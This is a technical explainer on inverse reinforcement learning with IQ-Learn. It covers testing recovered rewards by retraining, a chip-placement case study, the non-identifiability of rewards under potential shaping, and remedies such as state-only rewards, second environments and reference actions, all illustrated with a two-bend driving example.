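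A retraining run may also fail because of the reinforcement learning algorithm. Training the same algorithm on the true reward, if one is available, helps to show whether the algorithm or the recovered reward is at fault. The entropy coefficient should match the one used in IQ-Learn, because the original policy is optimal for its recovered reward only with that coefficient. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) uses the term "triviality bias" for the degeneration that a plain log-probability reward causes in language models.

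In *EvIL* (2024), new policies did poorly when trained on the final reward from inverse reinforcement learning, and some might never have improved however long they trained. Combining several reward models and resetting the policy during reward learning improved performance significantly. An evolutionary search over 300 generations then found a shaping term that made training more efficient, and with it new policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. Shaping does not change the best policy, so this last improvement shows that a reward can be adequate in theory and still be hard to learn from.

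The length of retraining matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on hand-written rewards that had been corrected using feedback. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the reward correction had used. These rewards did not come from demonstrations, but the same check is easy to apply to IQ-Learn by continuing to train after the return levels off and seeing whether it falls.

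Li, Vu and colleagues also trained on a frozen recovered reward in their language-model experiments, though they started from the fine-tuned model. A 2026 study of chip design went further by using a recovered reward on new problems.

### The chip-placement study

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied where to place the large blocks of a chip, such as memory, in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* Experts' finished layouts are available, but the reasons behind them are hard to write as a reward. Chen, Xue and colleagues assumed an order in which the blocks were placed and turned each layout into a sequence of states and actions. They used 50 layouts of one design from each of two benchmarks.

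They trained IQ-Learn on these sequences and computed the reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s'). The current state and the block's placement fully determine the next state, so they didn't need to average over possible next states. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on preferences, treating the expert's position for each block as better than a random one.

Their first measure was how often the expert's action got the highest reward among a set of randomly chosen legal actions:

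| Design | Random model | Wirelength reward | IQ-Learn | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (training) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| superblue1 (training) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ariane136 (new) | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| superblue18 (new) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

This measure is a flawed test of rewards because an expert may accept a low reward now for a better position later. The right action should have the highest Q-value, but not necessarily the highest immediate reward.

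The more important test was to train new policies on the frozen rewards with PPO. MaskPlace, an earlier method, was the control because it used the same policy network and training process but a reward based on wirelength. On superblue1, the policy trained on IQ-Learn's reward needed 121.5 metres of wire, compared with 139.4 for MaskPlace and 108.5 for the expert. It also had much less congestion than MaskPlace. On ariane133 its timing was better than MaskPlace's, but its wires were longer.

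Chen, Xue and colleagues then applied the superblue1 reward to seven other designs without retraining the reward model. IQ-Learn's reward had the best average rank among five methods on five of six measures, including wirelength, congestion and total timing violations. It ranked third on the sixth, the worst single timing violation.

A reward's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well its policy performs. On superblue18, the preference reward was no more accurate than a random model, yet its policy beat IQ-Learn's on four of the six measures.

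This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because new policies learned useful behaviour from the reward on designs that the reward model had never seen. But the comparison does not include a behavioural clone or the policy implied by the Q-network. Either might have placed the blocks equally well without reinforcement learning, so the study does not show that the reward was needed.

### Changing the dynamics

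The hardest test trains a new policy on the frozen reward after changing how the environment works, for example by moving a wall or icing the road. IQ-Learn's result depends on which form of the reward the user extracts.

The transition reward is equivalent to τ log π(a|s) under any dynamics. The original policy already maximises this reward plus entropy, as it does when a language model is trained on its own log-probabilities. The dry-road policy is therefore still the best one on the icy road, so with exact optimisation this form of the reward cannot help the driver adapt.

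The state-action reward can lead to a different policy on ice, but that policy may or may not be better, because the reward still depends on V(s') averaged over next states from the dry road. Garg and colleagues list this dependence on the dynamics as a limitation that prevents simple transfer to new environments.

A useful comparison therefore includes the old policy, unchanged, in the new environment. If retraining on the recovered reward does no better, the reward has added nothing to what the old policy already provided. If the true reward is available, a policy trained on it in the new environment shows how much improvement was possible.

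A recovered reward is worth testing under more than one change to the environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined reward networks trained on an expert's transitions in small grid worlds. Adding a second goal block distorted one network's rewards, but they still led to a good policy. In another altered world, the learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving a true return of zero.

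## Whether a recovered reward can serve as an objective

A policy is enough to repeat an expert's behaviour in the same environment. A learning objective should also favour what the expert wanted after the environment changes, for example when a driver has a different road or car. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 point that people's decision rules change with their environment, so predicting their choices in a new one requires knowing their actual rewards. Demonstrations from a single environment can't determine those rewards, even with unlimited data and a perfectly soft-optimal expert.

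### Many rewards for one policy

Let π_E be the expert's policy, with every action probability above zero, and let V be any function of the state. Define

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

Then π_E is the soft-optimal policy for r. The proof tries Q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + V(s) and has three steps:

1. The sum of exp Q over actions is exp V(s) times the sum of the probabilities, which is 1. The soft value of this Q is therefore V(s).
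2. Adding γE[V(s')] to r gives Q, so Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation for r.
3. That equation has only one solution, because the soft Bellman operator is a contraction. So Q is the optimal soft Q-function for r, and its policy, exp(Q − V), is π_E.

Conversely, if π_E is soft-optimal for some reward r, then log π_E = Q − V and Q = r + γE[V(s')], which rearrange to the same formula. The formula therefore gives exactly the rewards for which π_E is soft-optimal.

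The reward has one free number, V(s), for each state. With 1,000 states and three actions, a reward has 3,000 numbers. The policy fixes only 2,000 of them, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. More demonstrations improve the estimate of those 2,000 but provide no information about the other 1,000. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts the same number of free values, and Kang traces the result in econometrics to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

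The added terms are a form of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in a 1999 theorem. According to the restatement in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown. With known dynamics and no entropy term, even more rewards fit the expert's behaviour. For example, a reward of 1 for the expert's chosen action in each state and 0 for every other action always explains a deterministic expert.

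*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions and also covers the well-known ambiguity in the reward for state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

### The clone's log-probability as a reward

Setting V = 0 gives

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s)

Anyone with a good behavioural clone already has this reward. The dynamics do not appear in the reward, so the proof holds for any dynamics. This is why retraining on it could not help the driver adapt to ice.

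This reward explains the demonstrations perfectly but contains no information about the expert's goals beyond the behaviour itself. It rewards a driver for turning the wheel left, whatever the turn was meant to achieve. Fu and colleagues call such a reward heavily entangled, because it scores each action by what the best policy for the training environment would do.

Assuming that V is the same in every state also implies a strange expert, one who considers only the current step because no action can lead to a better or worse state. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods make this assumption without stating it. These methods give each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. When transitions are random, this amounts to assuming that the expert is short-sighted.

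### Two bends in the road

A two-state example shows how rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. On a road that bends left, steering left leaves the car centred and steering right leaves it off-centre, from either state. The driver gets a reward of 2 for each step that begins with the car centred and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Being centred is worth 2 more than being off-centre, so steering left is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 more than steering right. The soft-optimal driver steers left 86% of the time in both states.

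Suppose the reward is a bonus d for being centred plus a bonus e for steering left. Steering left is then worth e + 0.9d more than steering right. Any pair of bonuses with e + 0.9d = 1.8 produces the same driver. The formula allows only these rewards, up to an added constant.

On a road that bends right, steering left puts the car off-centre, so its advantage becomes e − 0.9d. The table compares three rewards from the family:

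| Reward | Bonus for being centred | Bonus for steering left | Steers left on left bend | Steers left on right bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| Log-probability | 0 | 1.8 | 86% | 86% |
| Smallest mean square | 0.90 | 0.99 | 86% | 55% |

Someone who had seen the driver only on the left bend could not tell these rewards apart. On the right bend, a learner trained on the true reward usually stays centred, while one trained on the log-probability usually leaves the lane.

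A shaped reward on state-action pairs includes the average of V(s') under the old dynamics. When an action starts leading to a different state, that average no longer matches the value of the state the car reaches, so the shaping terms no longer cancel. Fu and colleagues use the same argument to show that a shaped reward can fail after the dynamics change.

### Which reward IQ-Learn selects

IQ-Learn's penalty selects one reward from this family. As the penalty weakens towards zero, its only effect is to select, from the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour equally well, the one with the smallest mean square on the expert's state-action pairs.

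We can calculate that reward for the left bend. If runs start centred 86% of the time, which is also the long-run share, state and action are independent in the expert's data. After the best constant shift, the reward's mean square is about 0.12(d² + e²). This is 0.49 for the true reward, 0.39 for the log-probability, and 0.22 at its minimum, which occurs at the bonuses in the table's last row.

The penalty splits the explanation between the two bonuses because two moderate numbers have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. The calculation uses the driver's behaviour but not the reason for it. On the right bend, a learner trained on the selected reward would do slightly worse than one that steered at random. The transition reward is equivalent to the log-probability, so it would still make the learner steer left 86% of the time.

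IQ-Learn has a unique solution only because of its regulariser. If a hard limit of 1 on the size of the reward replaced the squared penalty, the true reward and the log-probability would both satisfy the limit after a constant shift, and the objective would have the same value for both.

Garg and colleagues say that the recovered reward depends on the environment's dynamics, "preventing trivial use on reward transfer settings". They suggest fitting an explicit reward model to the trained Q-function. That would make the reward easier to use, but it would not change which of the equivalent rewards is chosen.

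### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the example, this means e = 0, so d must be 2, which is the true reward. Fu and colleagues built AIRL around this assumption. Its discriminator has the form

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g is the reward and h accounts for shaping. When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs ½, so f equals log π_E. If the true reward depends only on the state and each action has a single possible result, g is the true reward plus a constant. Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward must depend only on the state to give the right policy under all possible dynamics.

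Kang sets out four conditions for this result:

- The true reward and g both depend only on the state.
- Each action in a state always leads to the same next state.
- The transitions cover all the states and link them together. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, and chains of such links must connect every state.
- Training reaches the exact solution.

A shuttle that always alternates between a depot and the road fails the third condition. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward at the depot and subtracting 10 on the road doesn't change its choices, because the 10 is discounted to 9 and the two changes cancel on each round trip from the depot.

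Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated the role of actions precisely enough. If every state has only one action, the expert makes no choices and so reveals nothing about the reward, even if all the states are linked. When transitions are random, the reward can be identified if the states are linked and there are as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. If two actions can each lead to any of three states, the expert's choice between them gives only one equation for two unknown differences in value. The missing equation then has to come from the rest of the environment.

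Random transitions also cause a problem for AIRL itself. f depends on the next state, but the target, log π_E(a|s), doesn't, so it may be impossible for f to equal the target.

Demonstrations can contradict the state-only assumption. In the two-state example, the assumption implies that the driver steers left equally often in both states, so a large difference between them would rule it out. But passing this test doesn't prove the assumption, because a driver who just likes steering left (e = 1.8, d = 0) also passes, and the method would wrongly recover a reward for being centred.

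Fu and colleagues report that AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the exact reward in random environments with 16 states and four actions. They also report optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes to the dynamics, where methods that ignored shaping failed. But in Gleave and colleagues' maze, AIRL's state-only reward failed even before the wall moved, possibly because of a gap in coverage.

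IQ-Learn's version for demonstrations without actions also learns state-only rewards, because the best reward in each state is then the same for every action. In a point maze, the recovered rewards were high on all sides of the goal, with no preferred direction of approach. The squared penalty still introduces an error. On the left bend with α = 1, the bonus for being centred would be about 1.33 instead of 2. It approaches 2 as the penalty weakens.

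### Watching the expert in a second environment

A second set of demonstrations can replace the assumption about states. The demonstrations on the left bend give e + 0.9d = 1.8. If the same driver steers left 14% of the time on a right bend, then e − 0.9d = −1.8. The only solution to both equations is e = 0 and d = 2.

Cao and colleagues prove this in general for two environments, or for two experts with the same reward but different discount factors. Their condition concerns pairs of functions w and w̃ that satisfy

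w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action

where the tilde marks the second environment. If at least one of the two functions must be constant in every such pair, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant, or else no single reward explains both experts. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes what happens when the condition fails: one shaping function in the first environment and another in the second can change the reward in the same way, so neither set of demonstrations reveals the change.

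The two environments also have to differ enough. Suppose two drivers on the left bend have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.01d, so an error of 0.05 in one driver's estimated log-odds changes d by 5. With the left and right bends, the difference is 1.8d, and the same error changes d by only 0.03. For a small data set, recording the expert in very different conditions is therefore better than collecting many slight variations.

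A run with a fixed end can serve the same purpose if the driver knows when it will end. If nothing after the end has any value, steering at the last step has no later consequences, so a driver with the true reward steers left 50% of the time at that step, while one with the log-probability reward still steers left 86% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that such runs can identify a reward that stays the same over time, provided the final reward is known and the actions have varied enough effects. The estimate requires many complete runs because the policy changes as the end approaches.

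Transfer may not require fully identifying the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments are enough for transfer even when some ambiguity remains. For games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also seeks less than full identification. It looks for a reward under which a player would respond to opponents approximately as they would under the true reward. Even this goal can be unattainable when the observations come from a single fixed pair of policies.

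### A reference action with a known reward

Economists usually take a different approach, which is to fix the reward of one action a₀ in each state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the reference action is replacement, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. Kang proves that this determines the whole reward if the policy, dynamics and discount factor are known. If the reward for a₀ is zero everywhere, the values satisfy

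V(s) = −log π_E(a₀|s) + γE[V(s')], with s' following a₀

This equation has a single solution, and inserting V into the formula for r gives the rewards of all the other actions. If a₀ has a known nonzero reward, that reward is added to the right-hand side.

On the left bend, the reference action is steering right, whose true reward is 2 when centred and 0 when off-centre. Since −log 0.142 = 1.95, the equation gives a value of 21.5 for being centred and 19.5 for being off-centre. The reward for steering left is then correctly recovered as 2 when centred and 0 when off-centre.

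Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true for explaining behaviour in the original environment, but a wrong reference value can produce the wrong policy when the environment changes. If we set the reward for steering right to zero in both states, the method gives d = 0 and e = 1.8, and the learner leaves the lane on the right bend, as it does with the log-probability reward. The reference reward therefore has to come from real knowledge, such as the price of an engine. The method also depends on the logarithm of π_E(a₀|s), which is hard to estimate if the expert rarely takes that action.

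A user who has neither a second environment nor a suitable reference action can still measure how much the ambiguity matters. They can add V(s) − γE[V(s')] to the recovered reward for several plausible functions V, with the expectation taken under the original dynamics, and solve for the best policy in the new environment each time. If the policies agree, the choice among those rewards doesn't matter there. If they disagree, as they do on the right bend, the user can ask the expert about the states where they differ.

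### Experts who make mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the expert is soft-optimal. If we also have to infer how well the expert pursues their aims, the ambiguity gets worse. A driver who wants to be centred and usually chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants to be off-centre and usually chooses badly. The second driver's rewards have the opposite sign, but this driver favours low-value actions as strongly as the first favours high-value ones, so the two differences cancel.

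Observing these two drivers in a second environment can't tell them apart, because they behave the same under any dynamics. But a learner trained to maximise the second driver's reward would leave the lane. Preferring the simpler explanation helps little, because the second explanation only reverses two signs, which makes it hardly any longer. A third explanation, that the driver steers left from habit and wants nothing in particular, is arguably simpler than either, though behaviour on the right bend could rule it out. We believe the first explanation because of what we know about drivers, so this knowledge is an input to the method.

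Smaller errors in the assumed behaviour also affect the reward. Suppose an impatient driver with γ = 0.5 chooses between a benefit of 1 now and a benefit of 5 in three steps. The driver discounts the later benefit to 5 × 0.125 = 0.625, so the immediate one has an advantage of 0.375. If an analyst assumes γ = 0.9, the same choices imply that the later benefit is only (1 − 0.375)/0.729, or about 0.86. Its true value is five times the immediate benefit, but it is smaller than the immediate benefit in the recovered reward. A patient learner trained on that reward would keep giving up the larger benefit.

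A better model of the expert's mistakes helps when there is independent evidence about them, such as a test of the driver's patience or eyesight. Without such evidence, a more flexible model allows even more combinations of aims and mistakes to fit the same demonstrations. Someone building an objective also has to decide which features of the behaviour to correct, because impatience could be a mistake or part of what the driver wants.

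### Causes missing from the record

The expert may also respond to something the demonstrations don't include. Suppose pedestrians are near a school 60% of the time. The driver sees them, but the recorded state doesn't include them. The driver slows down 90% of the time when they are present and 10% of the time when they are not. When pedestrians are present, the chance of a near miss is 10% if the car slows and 50% if it doesn't. Without pedestrians there are no near misses.

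In the recorded data, near misses follow 9.3% of the decisions to slow down and 7.1% of the decisions not to. The driver mostly slows when pedestrians are there, so slowing down appears to make near misses more likely. The driver slows down 58% of the time, so an analyst who treats these frequencies as the dynamics and assumes that the reward depends only on whether a near miss occurs would conclude that the driver seeks near misses.

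More data would only make this wrong conclusion more precise. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) approach such problems using diagrams that show which variables influence which others. They give a complete condition on these diagrams for when behavioural cloning can match the expert's performance. They also extend it to inverse reinforcement learning, where knowing something about the form of the reward can help a learner find a policy that consistently does better than the expert. In the school road example, the most direct remedy is to record the pedestrians.

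### Why learning a reward first can still help

A reward can be useful for learning even if it isn't the expert's true one. Every equivalent reward leads to the same policy in the original environment, so choosing the wrong one does no harm there. The 2026 survey on discrete choice quotes Ng and Russell's argument from 2000 that a reward is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy.

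The left bend shows how this can save data. The car is off-centre in about 14 of 100 recorded steps. A clone that treats the two states separately estimates the driver's off-centre behaviour from those 14 steps alone, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A state-only reward implies that the driver steers left equally often in both states, so all 100 steps contribute to the estimate and the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. But if the driver steers differently when off-centre, the restriction is wrong, and combining the data introduces an error that more demonstrations will not remove.

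Without a restriction on the reward, there is no such advantage over cloning, because the proof for V = 0 shows that every policy that gives all actions positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. MB-AIL's advantage over cloning also depended on a small class of rewards.

A learner that practises in the environment can also use a learned reward to evaluate actions in states the expert never visited, provided the reward is reasonable there. The survey quotes a claim that costs inferred from demonstrations have guided self-driving vehicles in unseen environments. Such successes are compatible with the proof, because a cost based on a few chosen features excludes most of the equivalent rewards. How well such a cost transfers then depends on whether the designer chose features that matter to the driver.
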